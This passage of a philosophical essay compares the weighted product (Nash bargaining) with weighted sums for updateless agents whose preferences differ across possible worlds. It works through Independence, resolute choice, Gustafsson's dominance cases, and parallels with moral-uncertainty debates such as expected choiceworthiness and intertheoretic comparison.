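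A second choice can reveal the difference. If the couple must choose between the two cities, they pick Boston, as they would with any rate below 2. If California becomes 80% likely, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, as they would with any rate above 2. No fixed rate strictly favours both choices. So Demski's statement holds for a single choice from a fixed set of policies, but not for the agent's choices from other sets.

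The agent could use the weights from its first bargain for every later choice. It would then obey Independence, but it would judge new policies by weights from a bargain that did not include those policies. If it bargains again instead, its weights can change.

### Can a fixed plan prevent the harm?

The usual argument against violating Independence is that other people can exploit those who do. Suppose Alice and Bob have a contract to move to Boston if the offer fails. They would pay a cent to change the fallback to Atlanta, since this raises the product from 17.2 to 18.04. If the offer fails and they then compare the cities afresh, they will pay another cent to change it back. Either way, they live where they would have lived anyway, but they are a cent poorer if the offer comes and two cents poorer if it fails.

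Garrabrant answers that they would refuse the second trade, because they chose Atlanta as part of a policy and still want to follow that policy after the offer fails.

*On The Independence Axiom* explains this answer with a theorem Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy Independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each choice, considers only what is still possible. An agent can therefore violate Independence and remain safe from this kind of exploitation if it carries out its plans but also considers what is no longer possible. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

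A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts what it will want later and plans around it. Alice and Bob would foresee switching to Boston, so they would never pay for the Atlanta contract. But they would then get the plan worth 17.2 when one worth 18.04 was available. The essay first presented this as another way to avoid exploitation, but its author added a correction after the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that such agents can still pay for something they could have kept for free.

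Thornley also raised an objection to resolute choice that Gustafsson has developed. When Alice and Bob move to Atlanta, either they act against what they now prefer, or they have changed their preferences to fit the plan, which does not defend their earlier preferences. The author replied that the agent's preference has always been about the whole course of events and never changes. This reply suits an updateless agent, which needs it anyway to explain why it pays Omega after seeing tails.

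Commitment therefore prevents the loss for an agent that is already updateless, as long as it has foreseen its choices. Garrabrant extends the example to a couple who accept the job without considering that it might fall through. When its funding disappears overnight, they ask what they would have chosen if they had thought about this earlier. With the gains above, and no coin tosses allowed, they would have chosen Atlanta if the chance of California was above one third and Boston if it was below. They now have to estimate a probability they never formed, after learning the result, and one of them gains from a high estimate.

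Commitment also gives the agent no reason to prefer the product. As one commenter on the essay noted, agents that obey Independence stick to their plans too. An updateless agent that maximises a weighted sum is just as safe from the two-cent loss. It also isn't tempted to switch, because its fixed rate makes it judge the two cities the same way before and after the offer fails.

### The 2026 debate about Independence

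*On The Independence Axiom* compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians eventually learned to do without. It draws support from a 2022 comment by Garrabrant, who argued that every known argument for expected utility assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once its observations rule them out, so the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to reject the theory. Dai replied to the essay that updateless decision theory arose partly from doubts about Independence. Its original formulation used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty only as a placeholder, and Dai still considers finding a replacement an open problem.

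Updatelessness undermines Hammond's argument, which requires the agent to ignore branches it can no longer reach. But Harsanyi's premises do not involve observations and can apply to preferences over whole policies, so an updateless agent can satisfy all of them.

Such an agent would find it harder to avoid an argument that Benja Fallenstein made in 2012. Fallenstein imagined a perfect reasoner that compares every complete plan in advance. If one plan would look better than another after one result of an experiment, and no worse after the other result, the reasoner should already prefer it. For Alice and Bob, this favours Boston as the fallback, because the two plans are equally good if the offer comes and the one with Boston is better if it doesn't.

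The essay responds that real agents act in time and cannot survey all possible histories at once. An updateless agent can't use this response, because it is supposed to survey them all, as Fallenstein's reasoner does. It can reject the argument only by insisting, as Garrabrant does, that Boston's value to the couple depends on what Bob would have received in California.

The essay's main example of a good rule that violates Independence also does little to support the product. In the example, an investor maximises the long-run growth of wealth, which amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth where returns multiply wealth. Commenters pointed out that the logarithm is then an ordinary utility function, which obeys Independence. The author replied that the investor uses a different function where gains add up instead of multiplying. But the product instead violates Independence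 because it averages utilities within each world before taking the logarithm.

Much of the debate concerned the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain €1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. Replacing an 89% chance of €1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both of the first two options produces the second pair, so Independence rules out holding both preferences. The essay defends holding both as a sensible response to the whole gamble, while Thornley suggests that people are avoiding the extra disappointment of missing a nearly certain prize.

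Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tested whether people regard such violations as mistakes. They asked subjects about both axioms and gambles, then let them revise any answers that conflicted. Of the violations they could clearly interpret, about 70% were intentional. They could classify almost half of the subjects, and about 52% of those rejected the axioms as a standard for their choices. This is evidence against dismissing violations as mistakes. It is weaker support for the product, because the subjects were choosing gambles for themselves, not dividing gains between parties.

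Gustafsson has also tried to derive Independence from sequences of choices. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* starts from the idea that a lottery gets better if we replace one of its outcomes with a preferred outcome at the same probability. Alice and Bob reject this when they refuse to replace Atlanta with Boston. One of the paper's arguments needs only minimal assumptions, but the arguments for versions of Independence strong enough for the standard derivation of expected utility need notably stronger ones.

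### Plans that are worse according to every theory

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson describes a different kind of harm, which can occur without a bookmaker. Someone has 50% credence in each of two moral theories and is about to hear news that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%. The news will also determine which choice they face.

| News favours | Choice | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
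|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

A person who always follows the more credible theory goes up whatever the news is. If theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the news favours it, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, the value is the same if theory 2 is true. Always going down is worth 4 on either theory. In general, if the news shifts credence by e, always going up is worth 3 + 4e, which is below 4 whenever e is less than 1/4. Gustafsson also constructs a longer case with the same kind of result, in which the stakes do not depend on the news.

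The argument covers five methods: following the most credible theory, choosing the option most likely to be right, the Borda rule (which scores an option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it), and normalising by range or by variance over the options at hand. Gustafsson then argues that it applies to every method that doesn't use comparisons between theories. Without such comparisons, all we can say after the news is that two theories disagree about two options and that one theory is slightly more credible. It is hard to see what one could do except follow the more credible theory.

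Gustafsson does not discuss the product. If the zeros are set at the worst available levels, maximising the product means going up with a probability of 60% after either kind of news. This plan has an expected value of 3.64 on each theory, which is still below 4. So the product avoids the step in Gustafsson's general argument but still leads to a plan that is worse on both theories.

Different zeros can prevent this. If both theories assign 0 to the same default and we measure gains from it, switching from down to up after news for theory 1 raises the gain on theory 1 by a quarter and lowers the gain on theory 2 by three quarters, so the product favours going down. But a fixed default does not solve the problem in general. Suppose two theories are equally credible, and an agent will have to divide one unit of a resource in one of two equally likely situations. In the first, the unit is worth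 3 if spent on theory 1's cause and 1 if spent on theory 2's. In the second, these values are reversed. If both theories assign 0 to receiving nothing, maximising the product splits the unit equally in either situation, for an expected gain of 1 on each theory. Giving the whole unit to the cause for which it is worth 3 would yield an expected gain of 1.5 on each.

An agent who applies the product once, to whole plans, finds the better plan in both cases. Gustafsson considers this solution for other methods, but objects that what someone should do now would then depend on options they can no longer reach. Sticking to the original plan may also mean ignoring new moral evidence, and there seems to be no special moment whose plans should bind all later choices.

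An updateless agent already accepts the first consequence, since it pays Omega because of a heads branch that it can no longer reach. It also doesn't have to ignore evidence, although in Gustafsson's case the best policy happens to prescribe the same act after either kind of news. The third objection remains, because the agent must still say why the prior standpoint has authority. With the product, choosing a different starting point can change the exchange rates as well as the probabilities.

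A weighted sum with fixed rates avoids the problem because it never picks a plan that is worse on every theory and doesn't depend on unreachable options. Gustafsson notes that this holds even if the rates are arbitrary, as long as they stay the same.

### One decision at a time or all together

The product can also miss a good compromise when two decisions are unrelated and no new information arrives between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She finds two moral theories equally credible. On the first, a form of utilitarianism, it is slightly better to kill one than to let two die, but much better to reduce extinction risk than to support the homeless. On the second, a form of common-sense morality, it is slightly better to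 support the homeless, but much worse to kill.

| Policy | Value on utilitarianism | Value on common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, with each theory's zero set at its worst level, she tosses a fair coin for each decision. The size of the stakes makes no difference because each decision has only two options. The four policies are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on both theories.

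If Jenny bargains over both decisions together, she can follow each theory on the decision where its stakes are higher. If we exclude the third policy, which is worse than the second on both theories, the lowest value on each theory is −10. The second policy, letting two die and giving the money to reduce extinction risk, has a value of 9 on each theory, which is a gain of 19 over the lowest value. Jenny chooses this policy because no other policy or mixture has a higher product of gains.

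A weighted sum that counts the units equally gives this answer either way. Letting two die loses 1 on the first theory and gains 19 on the second, while reducing extinction risk gains 19 on the first and loses 1 on the second. But the scales must be the same for both decisions, because if Jenny normalised each one separately, both would end in a tie.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious defect of the product, because nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime at once and there seems to be no privileged way to divide them into smaller problems. It is one of their two main reasons for tentatively preferring a version of the weighted sum. The other is that the product ranks a real compromise and a coin toss between extremes equally.

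An updateless agent is supposed to choose one policy for all its decisions, so in principle it bargains over everything together, but it still has to carry out the whole bargain. Suppose Jenny makes the compromise and lets two people die, then reconsiders the donation by itself and tosses a coin. The expected value is −0.5 on utilitarianism and 9.5 on common-sense morality. This is worse on utilitarianism than tossing a coin for both decisions, because she has made the concession without securing the donation that was meant to make up for it.

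## How far does the parallel with moral uncertainty hold?

Jenny knows what will happen if she kills one person or lets two die, but she doesn't know which moral theory is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Much of the work on combining utilities without a common unit comes from the debate about moral uncertainty, including the cases of Jenny, Abdullah and James. An updateless agent is uncertain about the world rather than about morality, so conclusions from that debate may not apply.

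The most popular proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. If someone has credence pᵢ in theory i, and Cᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of a is

p₁C₁(a) + p₂C₂(a) + …

The weighted sum requires a common unit. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* describes someone who divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing innocent people. Suppose she ought to kill one person only if this would save at least seven. It is hard to see what could make seven the right threshold rather than six or twelve.

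She could avoid the comparison by following whichever theory she finds most credible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that she would then choose an option that is slightly better according to a theory in which she has 51% credence, even if it is disastrous according to the other theory. Her choice would also depend on how finely she divided the theories. The same is true of acting only for the most likely world. If heads has a probability of 51%, splitting it into heads with rain and heads without rain could make tails the most likely world.

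The two problems correspond term by term:

| Moral uncertainty | Possible worlds |
|---|---|
| Moral theory | World |
| Credence in the theory | Probability of the world |
| Option | Policy |
| Choiceworthiness | Utility |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Weighted sum |
| Disagreement point | Zero point |
| Nash solution with credences as exponents | Weighted product |

Any theorem that uses only these terms holds for both problems. The problems differ in where the numbers come from and in which combinations of acts are possible.

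### How the choice of unit can reverse a decision

The mineshaft case from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows how much can depend on the unit. A rescuer can save either ten giraffes in one flooding shaft or twenty canaries in the other, and finds two moral views equally credible. On Peter Singer's utilitarianism, a canary's life is worth as much as a giraffe's. On Shelly Kagan's view, which gives animals different moral status, we can suppose that it is worth a quarter as much.

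Kaczmarek and colleagues set the value of a giraffe's life at 1 on both views. We could just as well set the value of a canary's life at 1 on both.

| Worth 1 on both views | Option | Singer | Kagan | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A giraffe's life | Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A giraffe's life | Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| A canary's life | Save the giraffes | 10 | 40 | 25 |
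| A canary's life | Save the canaries | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The change multiplies Kagan's numbers by four, which preserves each view's own ranking but reverses the decision. The rescuer should save the giraffes if each is worth more than two canaries. Measured in canaries, a giraffe is worth one or four, which averages 2.5, so the rescuer should save the giraffes. Measured in giraffes, a canary is worth one or a quarter, which averages 0.625. A giraffe is then worth only 1.6 canaries, so the rescuer should save the canaries instead.

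This is called the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other. Whichever one you pick, the other seems to hold 25% more on average, because it holds either twice as much or half as much.

The trouble comes from taking an arithmetic mean of ratios. The forum comment *Is the two-envelope problem, as you understand it, a problem for anything* notes that medians avoid it, because the reciprocal of the median is the median of the reciprocals. Geometric means have the same property. The geometric mean of 1 and 4 is 2, and that of 1 and ¼ is ½, so a giraffe is worth two canaries either way. If we measure gains relative to saving no animals, the weighted product ranks the two rescues equally in both units. With 21 canaries, it would rank saving the canaries higher in both.

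The same reversal can occur between worlds. Suppose an agent must decide before a fair coin toss whether to sell the family ring for $10,000. This time it wants both money and the ring however the coin lands, but it values the ring at $5,000 on heads and $20,000 on tails. Measured in dollars, the ring is worth $12,500 on average, so the agent should keep it. Measured in rings, $10,000 is worth two rings on heads and half a ring on tails, or 1.25 rings on average, so the agent should sell. The two calculations give opposite answers at any price between $8,000 and $12,500.

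Both calculations respect the agent's preferences on heads and on tails, but counting in dollars holds constant how much the agent cares about money, while counting in rings holds constant how much it cares about the ring. If the agent would care more about the ring on tails and just as much about money, it should count in dollars and keep the ring. If it would care less about money on tails and just as much about the ring, it should count in rings and sell it.

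### Comparing theories by what they say

Tarsney proposes to compare moral theories in this way, by looking for something that they value for the same reasons. Clara is sure that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is good in itself. We can measure pleasure in units called hedons, and define an aestheton as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty counts. If her credence that only pleasure matters is p, the expected value of an option is

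hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons.

If p is 0.6, an option that gives 4 hedons and 12 aesthetons has an expected value of 8.8, so 10 hedons alone would be better.

This assumes that a hedon matters equally on both theories. Tarsney accepts that it might not. For instance, Clara might think that only pleasure matters if morality is objective, but that several things matter if morality depends on what people value. She would then have no obvious reason to give a hedon the same value in both cases.

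Matching ratios are not enough to put two theories on a common scale. Andrew Sepielli once proposed finding options whose differences in value stand in the same ratios on both theories, and treating those differences as equal in size. According to Tarsney, Sepielli gave this up because several sets of options can match and lead to inconsistent scales. This happens in the mineshaft case. On both views, saving two giraffes is twice as good as saving one, and the same holds for canaries, but matching the views on giraffes gives a different unit from matching them on canaries.

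Simone's case is closer to the sale of the ring. She is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives the interests of badly-off people twice the weight of everyone else's. That theory might give the badly off more weight than utilitarianism does, or it might give everyone else less. Tarsney thinks this depends on the reasons behind the theory. The badly off count for more if the reason is that deprivation is bad beyond the unhappiness it causes, whereas well-off people count for less if the reason is that they cannot reasonably demand as much from others.

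If the theory offers no explanation, Tarsney suggests that we can still set bounds. The interests of the badly off matter at least as much as on utilitarianism, and at most twice as much. These bounds settle many of Simone's decisions. The agent with the ring can reason similarly if it knows that on tails it would care no less about the ring and no more about money. It should then keep the ring at any price below $8,000 and sell above $12,500, but it has no answer for prices in between.

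Tarsney's method therefore carries over to worlds in which the agent's aims overlap, but it doesn't help an agent that wants only money on heads and only the ring on tails. Tarsney concedes a similar limit for moral theories, and suggests comparing values within groups of theories that share enough content, then using some other procedure between groups. An updateless agent could likewise use the weighted sum within groups of worlds and the weighted product between them.

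Tarsney assumes that comparability is transitive: if theory 1 is comparable with theory 2, and theory 2 with theory 3, then theory 1 is comparable with theory 3. If the same held for worlds, a chain of small changes in aims could link very different worlds, and there would be no need to decide how large a change puts two worlds in different groups. But rough comparisons become less precise with each step. If each step only narrows the ratio between two units to between 1 and 2, then after ten steps the ratio between the first and last units could be anywhere from 1 to 1,024.

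### One description of value, or a decision about it

The philosopher Jennifer Carr suggests leaving theories out and having a person divide her credence among hypotheses about how valuable her options are, all stated in the same unit. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that this makes expected value well defined, but asks how anyone could justifiably arrive at such hypotheses.

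One of Aboodi's characters finds a numerical value function endorsed by Peter Singer and another by the philosopher W. D. Ross, and wants to use them to decide whether to eat fish. The character never thinks about moral theories, but averaging the two functions would still be arbitrary because nothing connects their units.

Another character, Inti, builds both hypotheses from her own conflicting intuitions. She assigns avoiding the fish a value of −1 on both, because her frustration at missing a meal she craves is equally bad either way. Eating the fish is worth 1 on the hypothesis that animal suffering is negligible and −6 on the hypothesis that it matters as much as human suffering. With equal credences, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she avoids the fish. Eating would be better only if she counted one unit on the first hypothesis as more than 2.5 units on the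 second.

An updateless agent can be in either position. If it works out its preferences on heads and on tails by imagining itself in each case, it may be able to hold one thing constant, as Inti does. If the utility functions come from separate sources, it has two lists of numbers with no common scale. Dai's function U, which assigns one number to everything that happens in all the worlds together, is the counterpart of Carr's single description. It also leaves open how an agent that starts with separate functions could justifiably arrive at it.

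Constructivists about these comparisons hold that the exchange rate between two theories is whatever would result from ideal deliberation about what to do when one is unsure which is true. They deny that there is an independent rate to discover. Jacob Ross's related proposal starts from judgements about particular dilemmas and works back to the rates that would support them. Tarsney objects that this does not explain why the rates hold.

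That objection is weaker for comparisons between worlds. If an agent would give up the ring on tails for $30,000 on heads but not for $20,000, it can explain this by how much it cares about each outcome, as it would explain any other preference. Constructivism therefore seems to work better for comparing preferences between worlds than between moral theories. But it only helps an agent that can reach a stable answer by deliberating, and an agent that finds the two outcomes incomparable may not be able to.

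### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict on the product

People who find none of these comparisons convincing have a reason to consider the product. In its favour, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that it needs no common unit, that splitting a theory into identical parts doesn't change the result, and that it responds to how important a decision is within each theory.

As in Jenny's case, the stakes matter only when the bargain includes other options. Suppose someone would very slightly enjoy eating meat, and has 60% credence that it is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it may well be right for this person to refrain. But if the person applies the product to this decision alone, with the zeros at the worst levels, it yields a 60% chance of eating meat. The same is true of worlds, since the agent has to compare the ring with other things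 it could gain or lose on tails to tell that the ring is a large part of what it wants there.

They mainly object to the kind of caution that the product involves. In one example, two theories are equally credible, and two states of nature are equally likely whichever theory is true.

| Act | Theory 1, state 1 | Theory 1, state 2 | Theory 2, state 1 | Theory 2, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
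| b | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the zeros at 0, act a has an expected gain of 1.5 on each theory, so its score is 1.5. Act b has gains of 2 and 1, so its score is √2, or about 1.41, and the product favours a. But if the numbers are comparable, both acts have an even chance of ending at 2 or 1. Choosing a then makes a bad result no less likely, and only spreads the chances more evenly between the theories.

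This is why the product ranks dividing a charity budget no higher than tossing a weighted coin for all of it. The same holds for the student. Her best timetable by the product gives her gains of 18 and 8, and so does a lottery with a 60% chance of ten medicine courses and a 40% chance of ten music courses. But the lottery leaves her with a 48% chance of no courses she loves, while the mixed timetable always includes some.

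A defender of the product can reply that her utilities already reflect how she feels about such risks. If she dreaded having no courses she loved, the first few would be worth more than the rest, and she would prefer the mixed timetable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a similar point in favour of expected choiceworthiness: diminishing returns to spending on each cause can also justify dividing a budget. The wish to compromise is therefore weak evidence for the product, whether the parties are theories or worlds.

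In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness with normalised units, because of Jenny's case and the product's indifference to such coin tosses. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better.

The draft identifies fanaticism as the best reason to resist its conclusion, because the product gives less influence to improbable theories with enormous stakes. This advantage only partly carries over to preferences held in different possible worlds. In one of its examples, Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but she devotes her life to them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Whether insects are sentient is arguably a question of fact. If Heiyau's values are the same either way, her uncertainty belongs inside a single utility function. An agent that uses the product still takes the ordinary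 expected value of that function, so the product does not protect her from fanaticism in this case.

### Bargaining as a marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining by attacking the analogy behind expected choiceworthiness. Supporters of expected choiceworthiness argue that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, by maximising an expected value. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a gambler can count every outcome in dollars, whereas it is controversial whether rival moral theories share any scale. They also think that a person torn between theories should look for a good compromise rather than a good gamble.

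The first reply also applies to possible worlds. A coin toss is a matter of fact, but if the agent's aims depend on it, its utilities for the two outcomes also lack a shared scale. Tarsney argues that the important distinction is between uncertainties that allow comparison and those that don't, rather than between moral and factual ones. An agent whose utility function varies between worlds illustrates this distinction.

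Kaczmarek and colleagues begin their case for compromise with an example about charity. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for local soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory that reverses these values. If she gives d% of her money to deworming and the units are comparable, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d, so to maximise it she should give everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it more attractive to split the money 60/40, as some large donors appear to do.

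In their model, each theory's representative owns a share of Jane's money, and the representatives depart from this split only if all of them gain. Suppose Jane gives equal credence to a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If the representatives spend their halves on fertility treatment and contraception, the effects cancel out and the result scores 0 on both theories. Spending everything on malaria nets scores 3 on each, so the representatives agree to do that. The credences determine the zero point by setting each representative's share, and the product itself has no exponents.

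This arrangement is harder to apply to worlds, because there are two natural ways to divide what the agent owns. If each world owns the resources in it, the zero point in counterfactual mugging is what the agent would do for each world separately, which is to refuse to pay Omega. If each world instead owns a chance to choose the whole policy, the zero point is the random-dictator lottery, in which the agent pays half the time if the coin is fair. We can't tell from the comparison with a market which division to use.

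Kaczmarek and colleagues also respond to the worry about randomising, suggesting that the person could take the option most likely to win the lottery that remains after bargaining. Someone with 90% credence that it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley would then never push him. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, the two options tie, so the agent could either pay or refuse.

The proposed answer to Jenny's problem is that she should consider all the plans she can decide on now. Most people can settle two choices at once, so she should bargain over both together. Awkwardly, a limited agent that becomes better at planning may choose differently, even though its values and probabilities have not changed, because the same decision becomes part of a larger bargain.

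One claimed advantage of the marketplace model does not carry over. George has some credence that he must give his savings to charity, but he mostly believes that he may either give them away or buy a car. Maximising expected choiceworthiness seems to require him to give everything, because giving is permissible on both views. In the marketplace, the representative of the permissive view has no reason to trade, so George may spend that view's share of his savings on the car. But a utility function has no counterpart to a moral permission. If nothing the agent does matters to it in one world, it has no reason to hold back resources that would benefit it in another.

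### Preferences that span the worlds

Edward Gracely, whom Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, holds that the "differing visions of different systems cannot be directly compared". If so, there is no standpoint outside the theories from which to compare a gain on one with a loss on another. An updateless agent may have such a standpoint for comparing worlds. Before the coin toss, it can ask whether it would accept losing the ring on tails in return for $10,000 on heads. If it has a stable answer to questions like this, it has an exchange rate, and the main argument for the product no longer applies.

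A person who is uncertain about morality is also a single chooser and could ask such questions. But if there are facts about how moral theories compare, her answers could be wrong, and if there are none, it is unclear what she would be trying to find out. The agent is asking only about its own values. It can still misjudge them or find that they don't settle the question, but its answers don't have to match anything beyond those values.

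This difference makes the case for the weighted sum stronger for worlds than for theories, but it does not help an agent that has only separate preferences on heads and on tails.

### One act or several

Under moral uncertainty, the same act is evaluated on every theory. If Jenny lets two people die, she does so whichever theory is true, and the act has choiceworthiness C₁(a) on one theory and C₂(a) on the other. But a policy can prescribe a different act in each possible world, so an agent that has local preferences and can tell the worlds apart often has no trade-off to make.

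Jenny's theories conflict because she has to act without finding out which is true. If someone were going to tell her first, she could plan to follow whichever theory turned out to be true, and this plan would be best by that theory's standards. Preferences held in different worlds conflict less often because an agent can usually observe which world it is in before acting, whereas nobody can tell Jenny which theory is true.

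The conflict arises again in three kinds of case. The student must choose one timetable before she knows what she will love, so her problem has the same structure as Jenny's. In counterfactual mugging, Omega links the two worlds. With cross-world preferences, each utility function assigns value to what happens in every world, much as a moral theory applies to acts wherever they occur.

Another difference is that moral theories have no natural fallback to use as a zero point, but if the agent can tell the possible worlds apart, it can use Demski's default, the updateful policy.

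The student cannot use this default so easily. She has no evidence about which world she is in, so an updateful policy that maximises expected utility would require a common unit. Thompson sampling would give her the 60/40 lottery between ten medicine courses and ten music courses, with utilities of 18 and 8 in the two worlds. If those are the zero points, no timetable or lottery improves on them in both worlds, so there are no gains to divide by maximising the product.
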